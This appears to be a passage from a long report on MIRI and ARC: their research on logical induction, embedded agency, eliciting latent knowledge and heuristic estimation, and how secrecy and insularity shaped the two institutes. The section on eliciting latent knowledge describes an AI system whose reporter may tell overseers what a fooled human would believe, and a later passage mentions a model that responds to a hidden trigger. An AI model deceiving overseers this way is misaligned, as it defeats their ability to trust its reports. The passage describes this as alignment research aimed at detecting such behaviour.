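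Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all resembled the argument for dividing a field's labor. Its staff weren't sure that their assessment was right, few other people worked on the problem, and MIRI was less likely than most groups to get money from traditional sources. They also noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy gave part of the money in recognition of MIRI's early writing on the alignment problem and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It warned that it would probably stop renewing its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

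### Logical induction

MIRI considered the fifth result better than its older work. No outside academic reviewed it in 2016, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published it later that year as *Logical Induction*.

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would be certain of every digit of π, even those nobody has computed. A real reasoner should assign about a 10% chance to a particular uncomputed digit being a 7, and revise that estimate as it calculates further. *Logical Induction* describes a way to do this by treating probabilities as prices in a market.

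1. Each day, the algorithm sets prices between $0 and $1 for a growing list of mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true.
2. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works out which statements are true.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly.
4. The prices pass the test if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

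Garrabrant and his coauthors proved that an algorithm can always set prices that pass the test. Each day, it simulates more traders and looks for prices at which their combined trades would make almost no money, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Many sensible properties follow from this test. If a trader can recognize a family of statements that all turn out to have proofs, the prices of those statements must rise, often long before the proofs arrive, because otherwise the trader could get rich by buying them. If no trader can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents. The algorithm also comes to trust its own future prices. Löb's theorem prevents agents that rely on proof from trusting themselves in this way, so this is progress on one of the obstacles behind the tiling problem.

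It is still far from a solution. The algorithm is much too slow to use, and most of its guarantees apply in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Trusting one's own later beliefs is also easier than trusting a successor that may have different goals.

In 2017 a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety gave logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy (2017) had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. It recommended a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

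Open Philanthropy made the larger grant even though its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical of the research. The review had made it more confident that MIRI had a small but real chance of producing something extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. The review is good evidence that MIRI could produce excellent mathematics, but it did much less to answer the more serious doubts about the work's relevance.

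### Embedded agency and finite factored sets

*Embedded Agency* (2018), MIRI's best-known later work, is a sequence by Abram Demski and Garrabrant that contains no major theorem. It explains what goes wrong when theories of rational choice treat an agent as outside its environment. A person playing a video game is outside the game and can consider each move separately from its effects, but an AI system is part of the world it acts on. The system has to reason about a world larger than itself and about its own choices, and it may have to build successors or keep its own parts from working against it.

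Reasoning about one's own choice can fail. In one example, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and takes whichever bill it can prove is worth more to it. One claim about this choice is "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing."

Suppose the agent found a proof of the claim. It would take the five, which would make the first half of the claim true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The agent can therefore prove that the claim is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, the claim does have a proof. An agent that acts on the first proof of this kind it finds can end up taking the five, even though nothing was wrong with the ten.

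The example shows that logical "if" statements are a poor guide to what would happen if an agent acted differently. *Embedded Agency* doesn't supply a replacement. Its main achievement was to give scattered puzzles like this one a single explanation, which made the agenda much easier for newcomers to understand.

Garrabrant's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) is more mathematical and offers a way to infer which of two variables came first without running an experiment. Judea Pearl's framework, the best-known one for causal inference, cannot do this for two correlated variables alone. Garrabrant also considers new variables defined from the original two.

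In an invented example, someone sends 1s 70% of the time and 0s 30% of the time over a noisy line that flips one bit in ten. An observer has a column of sent bits and a column of received bits but does not know which is which. The observer can define a third variable, the error, which records whether the two bits differ. They differ in 10% of cases whether the sent bit is 1 or 0, but in about 4.5% of cases when the received bit is 1 and about 21% when it is 0. The error is therefore independent of the sent bit but depends on the received bit. The simplest explanation is that the sent bit and the error are separate inputs that together determine the received bit.

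Garrabrant calls these ingredients factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value, and one variable comes before another if its history is only part of the other's. The sent bit's history contains only the sent bit, while the received bit's history also contains the error. His main theorem is that the histories of two variables have no factors in common exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable.

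The method can't find an order if the sender used 0s and 1s equally often, because the error would then be independent of both columns. It is attractive for alignment because a theory of agents needs to distinguish what an agent decides from what follows from its decision, preferably without a person first choosing the right variables. The framework helps researchers state such questions but gives no practical way to find the relevant factors in a neural network.

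People still disagree about how valuable this work was. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time". The employee thought many of the team's ideas had become basic to AI researchers' discussions of agency, but that a separate, mostly unpublished research push in 2020 and 2021 had achieved essentially nothing.

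One commenter asked for a list of MIRI's recent outputs with their costs, and asked how MIRI knew which projects had succeeded. The employee replied that MIRI sought donors who would pay for varied experiments without a full justification of each, and that other donors should give it less. Much of the remaining criticism was about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky understands deep learning well enough to support his predictions, which had little bearing on the quality of the older mathematics. Nobody in the discussion offered a technical assessment comparable to the one from 2016.

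### ARC's route from a question to a method

ARC also began by stating a problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan it might carry out. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may in some sense know that the diamond is gone, even though the picture it predicts still appears to show it.

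Developers could train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but only on cases where people know the right answer. A reporter that translates what the system knows into plain language would get all of those cases right, but so would one that predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the person has been fooled, and developers can't include those cases in the training data with correct labels.

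Christiano and his coauthors considered many ways to favor the honest reporter and described how each might fail. They found none that always works. In its 2025 job posting, ARC still referred applicants to their report for its high-level agenda, although ARC's staff had spent most of the previous few years on heuristic explanations.

The two problems are connected. If developers had an explanation of why the system normally expects to see a diamond, they could notice when it expects to see one for a different reason, such as a photograph. This idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, would help with the original problem if it worked. But a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture and that work on it was mostly on hold. ARC has therefore made most of its recent progress on a different part of its plan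 from the one that would solve the vault problem.

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu, began that other part. It extended the reasoning of the twin primes example to other calculations, including those inside neural networks. Suppose two neurons are each active on 10% of inputs. The default estimate is that both are active on 1%. If somebody shows that a shared input gives them a covariance of 0.05, the estimate rises to 6%.

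Logical induction also gives probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, but its traders can make money by betting that new cases will resemble old ones, the kind of inference ARC wants to avoid. Christiano and his coauthors described what a good estimator should do and gave some partial examples, but they left constructing a general one as an open problem.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton brought the idea closer to practice in a paper on rare outputs of language models, which the posting lists as a spotlight paper at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. They used transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, but with only one, two or four layers. They generated text from each of eight simple distributions and asked how often the model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular unlikely one.

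The researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times to get the true frequencies of tokens, and chose tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method the equivalent of only about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

They compared two kinds of method:

- Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the rare token more likely, samples those inputs more often, and then corrects for having done so.
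- Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the network's internal activity and uses it to estimate events that never occurred in the sample. In one version, Wu and Hilton split the activity just before the output into two parts and presumed that the parts were independent. They could then pair every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

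Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. This was awkward for ARC, because activation extrapolation is closer to its own approach. Importance sampling works only if the search can find inputs that lead to the rare output, and a dangerous model might respond to a trigger that no search would find. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random parameters.

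### What ARC achieved in 2025 and 2026

ARC's clearest success so far is with these random networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a 2026 result on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each neuron combines the outputs of the whole previous layer. The task is to estimate a network's average output on random inputs from its parameters, without running it.

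The method, cumulant propagation, first appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper. Cumulants are summary statistics such as averages, variances and covariances, and more complicated ones involving three or more neurons. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, uses them to estimate those of the first layer, and drops the terms that matter too little to justify the computation they require. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the output.

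For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling to within an error of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width of the network. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating a probability of one in 100 million to within 30% with about as much arithmetic as a million samples would need.

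Those figures count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize them for real hardware. ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several other random problems, including estimating the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of every plane in a random set, and the number of ways to satisfy a random list of logical conditions. ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling on these two problems. They are further behind on the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s, which is a sum over all the ways to match the matrix's rows with its columns. In 2025 ARC had listed permanents of matrices of 1s and −1s among the problems it had solved, but that version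 turned out to be trivial.

ARC's result applies to random networks, which nobody needs to align. ARC compares it to the first step of a proof by induction, which proves a statement for the simplest case. The second step of such a proof shows that each case leads to the next. For ARC, that means updating the estimate as training changes the network, which it expects to be much harder. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last set of parameters, but it had not fully solved even that case.

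ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how much work remains. It is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC has studied three of these closely.

| Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Everything, including the error rate of about 1 in 13,000 |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less everything, with estimates about as efficient as sampling |
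| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | What some neurons do, but not enough for an estimate that competes with sampling |

In the largest of the three networks, ARC's researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, or the largest apart from one particular entry. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but they could not account for most of the neurons in the trained network. They would consider matching sampling on the trained network a major breakthrough, and large language models have billions of parameters.

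In May 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its estimates for random networks in a contest, and acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, lists $100,000 in prizes. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, so the results will test ARC's belief that the best algorithms use no sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives a closing date of October 17, 2026.

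*A technique census of Phase 1*, a post on the contest's forum, cites one contestant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own. Almost none of those 864 came with a public explanation. Contestants competing on score have good reason to keep their methods private, so ARC may learn that a better algorithm exists before it learns how the algorithm works.

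### Whether the work needed an institute

Some of this work might have appeared without MIRI or ARC. Philosophers and logicians had written about probabilities for mathematical statements since at least the 1960s, so somebody might eventually have found something like logical induction, though it probably would have taken longer. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that MIRI had worked on AI risk for many years when few others did. It also thought MIRI generally did not draw researchers away from places where they would do more good.

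ARC's result on random networks is better evidence for the value of keeping a team together than the low-probability paper is. ARC's researchers introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but found the details that made it beat sampling only after they made that their goal in 2025. A one-year grant for the original idea would have run out long before then. A good machine learning group at a university could have done the low-probability paper's experiments once somebody had stated the problem.

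An institute can also start work that others take up. In Arb's Shallow Review, the entry on ARC's agenda, *Heuristic explanations*, includes a paper by John Dunbar on wide neural networks and the no-coincidence conjecture. He could not have written it in that form if ARC had not already published the conjecture.

The closest thing to an experiment came in 2024, when MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. Demski continued on grants and donations, and wrote *Understanding Trust* with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, whom he was mentoring. The paper is about when an agent that can modify itself should trust the result, and it treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), any action may disrupt the agent's own reasoning. This is more realistic, since a physical machine can damage itself by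 accident. Demski considers the second paper an incremental improvement.

Sam Eisenstat, another former member of the team, published *Condensation*, a mathematical theory of concepts that deals with how to organize information so that someone can answer a question without looking through all of it. For example, if a notebook contains weather records for 20 towns, it is more efficient to describe a storm once, on a page that the affected towns' entries refer to, than to repeat the description in each entry. Eisenstat shows that, under certain conditions, two people who organize the same information efficiently will end up with roughly corresponding pages. If AI systems and people form concepts in a similar way, this result might help people identify what a system is thinking about. It is not yet known whether neural networks organize information efficiently enough for the theorem to apply.

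Demski says *Condensation* is the main reason he hopes researchers will soon be able to define ideas such as agency and alignment in a way that still holds when an agent's concepts change. He is an expert on the subject, but also a former colleague of Eisenstat's. No funder has published a review of this newer work like Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, so it is hard to say whether the newer work is better or worse than what the team produced at MIRI.

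The two men's work since 2024 shows that experienced researchers can continue without the institute and even train a few newcomers. But both had already spent years at MIRI, with salaries and colleagues who understood the problems, so their work is weak evidence that someone who started out alone could have done the same.

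## How a small institute becomes hard for outsiders to follow

Most of the people who could judge MIRI's or ARC's research in detail have worked at one of them. MIRI partly chose this when it decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private. ARC's staff wanted outsiders to understand their agenda, but the fullest version of it stayed in the heads of Paul Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu.

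### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced a policy that MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy came with a new line of research. MIRI was still working on agent foundations, but it had also begun to write software, much of it in Haskell, to test its researchers' intuitions. One hope was to replace gradient descent, the repeated small corrections that train a neural network, with a method that people could understand from the start. Soares described all of this work as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten, he could not make sense of the claim that infinity plus eight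 is still infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

Soares's most serious reason for secrecy was that a better understanding of how to direct an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for each result, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't speed up any calculation, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery of that sort. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the invention of machine learning. Soares thought that nobody could tell in advance which of the two MIRI's results would resemble, and that MIRI could always publish later.

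Soares also thought that openness was making his researchers timid. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. MIRI experimented with closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. People reported thinking more freely there. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and worry later about whether it was safe to publish.

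The remaining reasons were more practical. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose. He concluded that these readers weren't getting much from his explanations anyway.

These arguments conflict, because if hardly anyone could understand or use MIRI's notes, publishing them was unlikely to help an AI company soon. Soares answered that the danger might only appear five or ten years later. But he accepted that MIRI's ideas would have little influence on AI capabilities if deep learning was already close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work). He didn't want to rely on that, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Given deep learning's success since then, the danger from publishing looks smaller than it did in 2018.

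MIRI still published some of its work. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) included news of the policy alongside *Embedded Agency* and several new posts on alignment. An outside researcher whom MIRI funded said the policy had no direct effect on them, and they continued to publish most of their work. The secrecy mainly covered the new software research. While working on that research, Shlegeris invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, but he described the work only in general terms, as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things.

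### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she says that research there became very secretive before MIRI announced any policy. Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since an honest answer might reveal that someone had a secret project. Instead, researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor says she learned almost nothing about the secret projects. Other people dispute much of her wider account of life around MIRI, but the argument about this rule was mostly over whether it made sense.

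Several readers defended the practice of telling people only what they need to know. One noted that military and intelligence organizations do the same, because even trustworthy people sometimes let things slip. Another suggested that an organization should have such rules before it discovers anything dangerous, since it may be too late to introduce them afterwards.

Taylor replied that the rule protected almost nothing. It hid who was working on a secret project, and a rival could hardly have learned anything about AI from that. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was.

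Taylor's argument is stronger. The comparison with the military also works best when somebody already has a design and can decide who needs which piece of it. In early theoretical research, nobody knows in advance which ideas belong together. Soares's own announcement describes how, while working on MIRI's new research, he came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which belonged to the old agenda. He made the connection because he knew both subjects. If two colleagues had each known only one of them, an executive would have had to guess that they should talk.

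A later project at MIRI was arranged differently, with secrecy around a whole team. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discussed it publicly, and three more members of the team added their own accounts. Bird Concept and Raemon are the online names of the two interviewers. From September 2022, Kwa and a few others, most of them quite new to research, studied idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Soares mentored them, meeting them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six.

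As Kwa understood the rules, team members needed Soares's approval to share anything he told them, but could share their own ideas as they saw fit. This was hard to apply because they had joined to learn Soares's way of thinking, so most of their ideas drew partly on his. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which thoughts came from which, and this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team. He thought they could do good work without those ideas if they were good at research, and that their chance of success was too low to justify the risk.

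Soares later described the rules differently, saying he had agreed with one member, Vivek Hebbar, that the team's duty of privacy would be to Hebbar and his judgment, not to Soares. He accepted that the rest of the team might never have understood this, in which case they were more secretive than they had to be.

Kwa later made what he called a very rough estimate of the danger. He gave Soares's way of thinking a 15% chance of being useful to people building more powerful AI. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading to them even if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if the team talked to many people without publishing. On those figures, talking freely would have raised the risk from about 2% to 7.5%. While he was on the project, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, in which case the risk would have risen from about 7% to 22.5%. A careful person could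 refuse to take a risk of that size for a junior team's research. But Kwa was multiplying guesses about events that nobody has observed, and he admitted that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases.

Late in the project, Kwa's team talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had left MIRI by then. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for much easy progress to remain.

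Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable. He said he had learned more in six months than ever before, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and its difficulties in communicating with Soares, so secrecy was at most one of several causes. But secrecy did prevent the team from describing the project to an experienced outsider in its first month, which would have been the easiest way to discover the other causes.

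### What the policy cost MIRI and everyone else

Soares had expected substantial drawbacks: harder recruiting and fundraising, less help for researchers elsewhere, less feedback from visitors and other scientists, and the trouble of keeping secrets. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruiting, and he wasn't very worried about helping outsiders less. He thought MIRI would probably face the other drawbacks in full. MIRI therefore knowingly gave up much of its outside feedback so that it could work faster.

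MIRI kept hiring at first. Its goal was ten new research staff over 2018 and 2019, and it had added two when it launched its 2018 fundraiser, days after announcing its secrecy policy. By the time of *2018 in review* (2019), it had added three and expected six to eight by the end of 2019. These numbers can't isolate the effect of secrecy, because many candidates were already talking to MIRI and because it had begun looking for engineers as well as an unusual kind of mathematician.

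Secrecy explains only part of why donors found MIRI hard to assess. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader suggested that MIRI could at least give the general type of any project too dangerous to describe and the hours spent on it. An employee replied that MIRI had kept research private for fear of speeding up AI, but that this wasn't why it hadn't published a full list of its outputs and spending.

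MIRI's secrecy kept other researchers from learning from its failures. *A Quick List of Some Problems in AI Alignment As A Field* complains that, in some areas, nobody really knows what MIRI has tried or whether it worked. The complaint is fair, even though its writer found the secrecy understandable. When a field spreads its people over several approaches, they need to hear when one of them reaches a dead end. Otherwise the next person may spend a year rediscovering it.

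In 2024, after MIRI had closed his team, Abram Demski said he thought secret research was significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. Highly secretive work had left him feeling somewhat burned out. There had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to him what.

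Demski still believed that some work should be secret, roughly work on dangerous AI capabilities. That makes him a more credible critic than somebody who opposes all secrecy, though he had also just lost his job at MIRI. Nobody can compare MIRI with a version of itself that stayed open, and Soares could cite only his researchers' reports that they felt freer working in private. That is a real benefit, but people can also feel freer because nobody is there to tell them they are wrong.

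### Knowledge that stays in a few heads

Hebbar remarked in the dialogue about Kwa's project that, when a problem is still informal, one person can understand it well enough to work on it but be unable to convey that understanding to anyone else. This can happen even where nothing is secret.

David Matolcsi ran into this difficulty at ARC, where he was a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025. He noticed that nobody had written down many of the main questions the team was working on, so people considering applying knew little about what they would be joining. Soon after he arrived, he volunteered to write public explanations of the plan, including the obstacles the team saw, and ARC was very supportive.

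He wanted to present the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, who understood it best. He repeatedly found that he couldn't, so he put off writing until he understood their positions better, but he never felt that he did. He published his account after leaving, partly because his memories were fading and ARC's ideas were changing in ways he could no longer see. He warned that it probably still contained serious misrepresentations.

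By then Matolcsi had become very skeptical that the agenda could succeed, and most of what he wrote was about its obstacles. ARC still supported him in publishing it, which rules out the most suspicious explanation for the earlier silence, that ARC wanted to avoid criticism. Matolcsi partly blamed himself, since he had taken on the job and not done it. ARC's team was so small that it could go quiet because one person was stuck.

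Critics could use the story to argue that the agenda is too vague for anyone to explain, and supporters could reply that Matolcsi didn't understand it. Both are probably partly right. In 2026 Christiano wrote that on one important question Matolcsi had gone "a bit out on a limb", because ARC had no clear view of it in 2025. Part of what Matolcsi was trying to write down was still unsettled. This would explain why an able colleague with full access could not, in fifteen months, produce a version of the agenda that its originators recognized.

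The criticism was still useful. One member of ARC's staff first replied that ARC could set aside Matolcsi's main worry, about behavior that a network copies from patterns in its training data. After more thought and discussion with others, the same person agreed that ARC could not avoid the problem in any realistic use and should start working on it sooner. Christiano returned to the discussion in 2026 with answers that he considered clearer and easier to prove wrong. The person who replied thanked him but no longer followed the work closely enough to engage with them. When critics have to work at an institute to understand it, their criticism starts to go out of date once they leave.

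### How a team drifts away from everyone else

Neither secrecy nor one unfinished explanation is enough to isolate an institute for good. It becomes insular gradually, through choices that each make sense.

A small institute usually starts to become hard for outsiders to follow through its hiring. A team of eight doesn't have time to keep defending its premises, so it looks for people who already accept them. Soares wrote that MIRI had once required an extremely close match in "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth asking. It relaxed this in 2018 but still wanted people who were fairly close. He also advised readers that anyone who wasn't excited by MIRI's older theories probably wouldn't like its new work. This advice was honest and useful to applicants, but it also meant that the people best placed to question the approach would be unlikely to join.

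The team then develops its own vocabulary. A term such as "deconfusion" saves time among people who have discussed it for years but is almost useless to anyone else. Even people inside the institute sometimes misunderstand such terms. Kwa's team began by trying to understand the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a point when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that had kept it safe. Peter Barnett, another member, said they didn't really understand that idea or Soares's wider views at first. He thought it took the team until about June 2023, nine months after the start, to understand what Soares wanted. They had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising.

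Journals and conferences could correct some of this, but they judge conceptual research poorly. Soares complained that AI has no venue where a researcher can report becoming less confused about something. The new insight usually sounds obvious once stated, so reviewers see nothing impressive. He admitted that his own academic papers had therefore done a bad job of explaining what he used to be confused about. The problem is real, but it also gives an institute an excuse to dismiss any bad review.

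The people who understand enough to object are mostly employees, who may have reasons to keep quiet. Kwa said his team learned to voice less disagreement with Soares than they felt, because he became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken. Kwa didn't hold this against him, and Gillen thought Soares had been an extremely valuable mentor. A university student with the same difficulty could ask another professor in the department, but Kwa's team had no one else to ask about Soares's views and, as they understood the rules, needed his permission to look for someone outside.

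### Whether early ideas need shelter

The best defence of a closed group is that it protects new ideas from early criticism. Someone with a promising but confused intuition will lose most arguments against people with a well-developed theory, even if the intuition is right. Soares thought that solitary or isolated people had often done early scientific work because they could slowly form their own concepts instead of translating each thought into the language of their day. He compared this to "stealth mode", in which startup founders keep their product quiet so they can concentrate on it.

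Soares's main example was Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism in the nineteenth century without being able to express it mathematically. James Clerk Maxwell later turned hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes and diagrams into a few equations. Soares argued that most scientists lost nothing by waiting for Maxwell.

The example supports only part of his policy. It is a good reason to forgive early work for being hard to read, but it is also a reason not to withhold that work. Faraday published his experiments at length in the Royal Society's journal, and Maxwell learned the subject by reading them. If Faraday had kept his results private until he could state them clearly, Maxwell would not have had them to work from.

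MIRI's earlier history gives the defence better support. One reader of the 2018 announcement estimated that MIRI's researchers had put about four years of work into problems he couldn't follow at all, until *Embedded Agency* explained them in a way he could understand. Most of the time he had spent on the earlier papers was wasted, so he didn't mind if MIRI again said little for the next three or four years. MIRI also kept logical induction confidential until publishing it in 2016.

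In both cases, the privacy or obscurity ended with something outsiders could read. MIRI began withholding work in 2018 with no deadline for producing anything similar. Outsiders can't tell whether better criticism would have saved the research push of 2020 and 2021, which an employee considered a failure, or only ended it sooner. Ending it sooner would still have saved time for the people working on it.

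Kwa proposed the opposite order. He didn't expect the team to make a breakthrough all at once, so it could have worked in public until it began to get impressive results and then gone private. This would give new researchers criticism when they need it most. Somebody who shares Soares's worries would answer that the dangerous part of an idea may be visible only after others have built on it. Kwa's order seems much better for a beginner's project with no results, but the choice is closer for somebody with a record of original discoveries.

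ARC's case gives more support to sheltering researchers from outside criticism. Christiano says that ARC has dropped some of the ideas that Matolcsi criticized in 2025, so an outsider who had spent months attacking the old version would have wasted part of that effort. But ARC's researchers didn't need protection from the criticism. They read it, answered it, changed their minds about one important point and kept working on the agenda. They could do this because their salaries didn't depend on winning the argument, and an institute that provides such job security has less need to shield its researchers from objections.

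### What has made the work easier to follow

Public explanations have helped most when somebody other than the originator worked on them, or when the originator started from the beginning, as in *Embedded Agency*. Even an unplanned explanation can improve the writer's own thinking. In the dialogue about his time at MIRI, Kwa argued for experiments over theory, partly by claiming that more data would have made relativity easy to discover. A reader's comment changed his mind about that claim, and he added a note saying so. The correction came within days of publication, after a year in which hardly anybody outside the team could comment on his reasoning.

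After leaving MIRI, Demski said he hoped to write more for the public and to hold more of his research calls as open discussions. He had tried this a little and thought it was going well. Open calls let outsiders hear the ideas a researcher tries and rejects, which a finished paper leaves out. But someone who doesn't already care about the tiling problem is unlikely to have the patience to sit through them.

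Visitors to ARC get closer to the work than any reader can, because they have time to learn the vocabulary and ask basic questions. Those ARC hires stop being outsiders, but visitors who return to a university or another safety group can explain the agenda to people who would never apply to ARC, and so may do more to reduce insularity.

Publishing at mainstream venues brings in critics who don't accept the agenda's premises. ICLR's reviewers could judge ARC's work on rare outputs of language models as a limited claim about estimation methods, without deciding whether heuristic explanations will ever make a powerful AI system safe. Similarly, a contestant in ARC's estimation contest can beat ARC's method without having heard of the no-coincidence principle. Peer review and the contest are both good tests of parts of the agenda, but a team could pass many such tests even if its overall plan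 were hopeless.

The ILIAD conference tries to provide reviewers for the larger questions. Its first meeting, in Berkeley in 2024, drew more than a hundred people interested in mathematical approaches to alignment, including agent foundations and theories of how neural networks learn. Nine workshop papers from that meeting made up the first issue of its proceedings. For the second issue, the editors planned to pay reviewers and publish abstracts written by them, so that each paper would come with a summary by someone other than its author.

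Writing a reviewer's abstract is a smaller version of the task Matolcsi failed at, and the result would quickly show an author whether a competent reader had understood the paper. ILIAD also gives researchers from several small groups a reason to learn one another's technical language. But most people who attend a conference on the mathematics of alignment already think such mathematics is worth doing. Although they can find mistakes in proofs and unclear definitions, they are less likely than an ordinary machine learning researcher to ask why anyone needs the theorem.

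## How an institute decides whether to continue, revise or stop its agenda

The founders of a dedicated institute usually know that their plan will probably fail, so somebody has to notice if it does. But most of the people who understand the work well enough to judge it have spent years on it and have several reasons to continue.

### How an institute could get stuck

Agenda lock-in can start with who joins and who leaves, even when everyone is honest. An institute with one agenda hires people who find that agenda promising, and those who change their minds tend to resign. David Matolcsi left ARC because he had become skeptical of its plan. He gave the full plan roughly no chance of working and recalled that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

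Suppose five researchers at an institute put their plan's chance of success at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, an average of 10.4%. If the two most doubtful leave, the average rises to 15%. A director who asks the remaining staff will find more confidence than before, even though nobody has learned anything new about the plan.

Those who stay also acquire skills that are less useful elsewhere. When MIRI gave up its main line of research in 2020, some staff left because it was moving away from work that particularly suited them, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). A director who persuaded such people to join has a reason to put off ending the agenda.

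A narrow mission adds to the difficulty, because the leaders of an organization that exists to pursue one idea can't drop it without arguing that the organization should close. Neither MIRI nor ARC has this problem. ARC describes its mission as aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, and mentions explanations of neural networks only as its current research. MIRI's leaders have said they don't want any particular strategy to become part of the organization's identity, so that they can discard one that turns out to be wrong.

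Donors can also hold an institute to its old plan, especially if they gave money for that plan. There is little sign that this happened at MIRI. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It then told supporters that its research was in transition, and skipped its winter fundraiser, waiting until it had firmer plans to present.

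ARC is more exposed to a different problem, the lack of a rival team inside the institute. In a university department, somebody with another theory competes for the same posts and students, and will readily point out that a colleague's program is failing. At an institute with one agenda, hardly anyone's job improves if it stops. MIRI had several research programs at once, so its leaders could close one without closing the organization.

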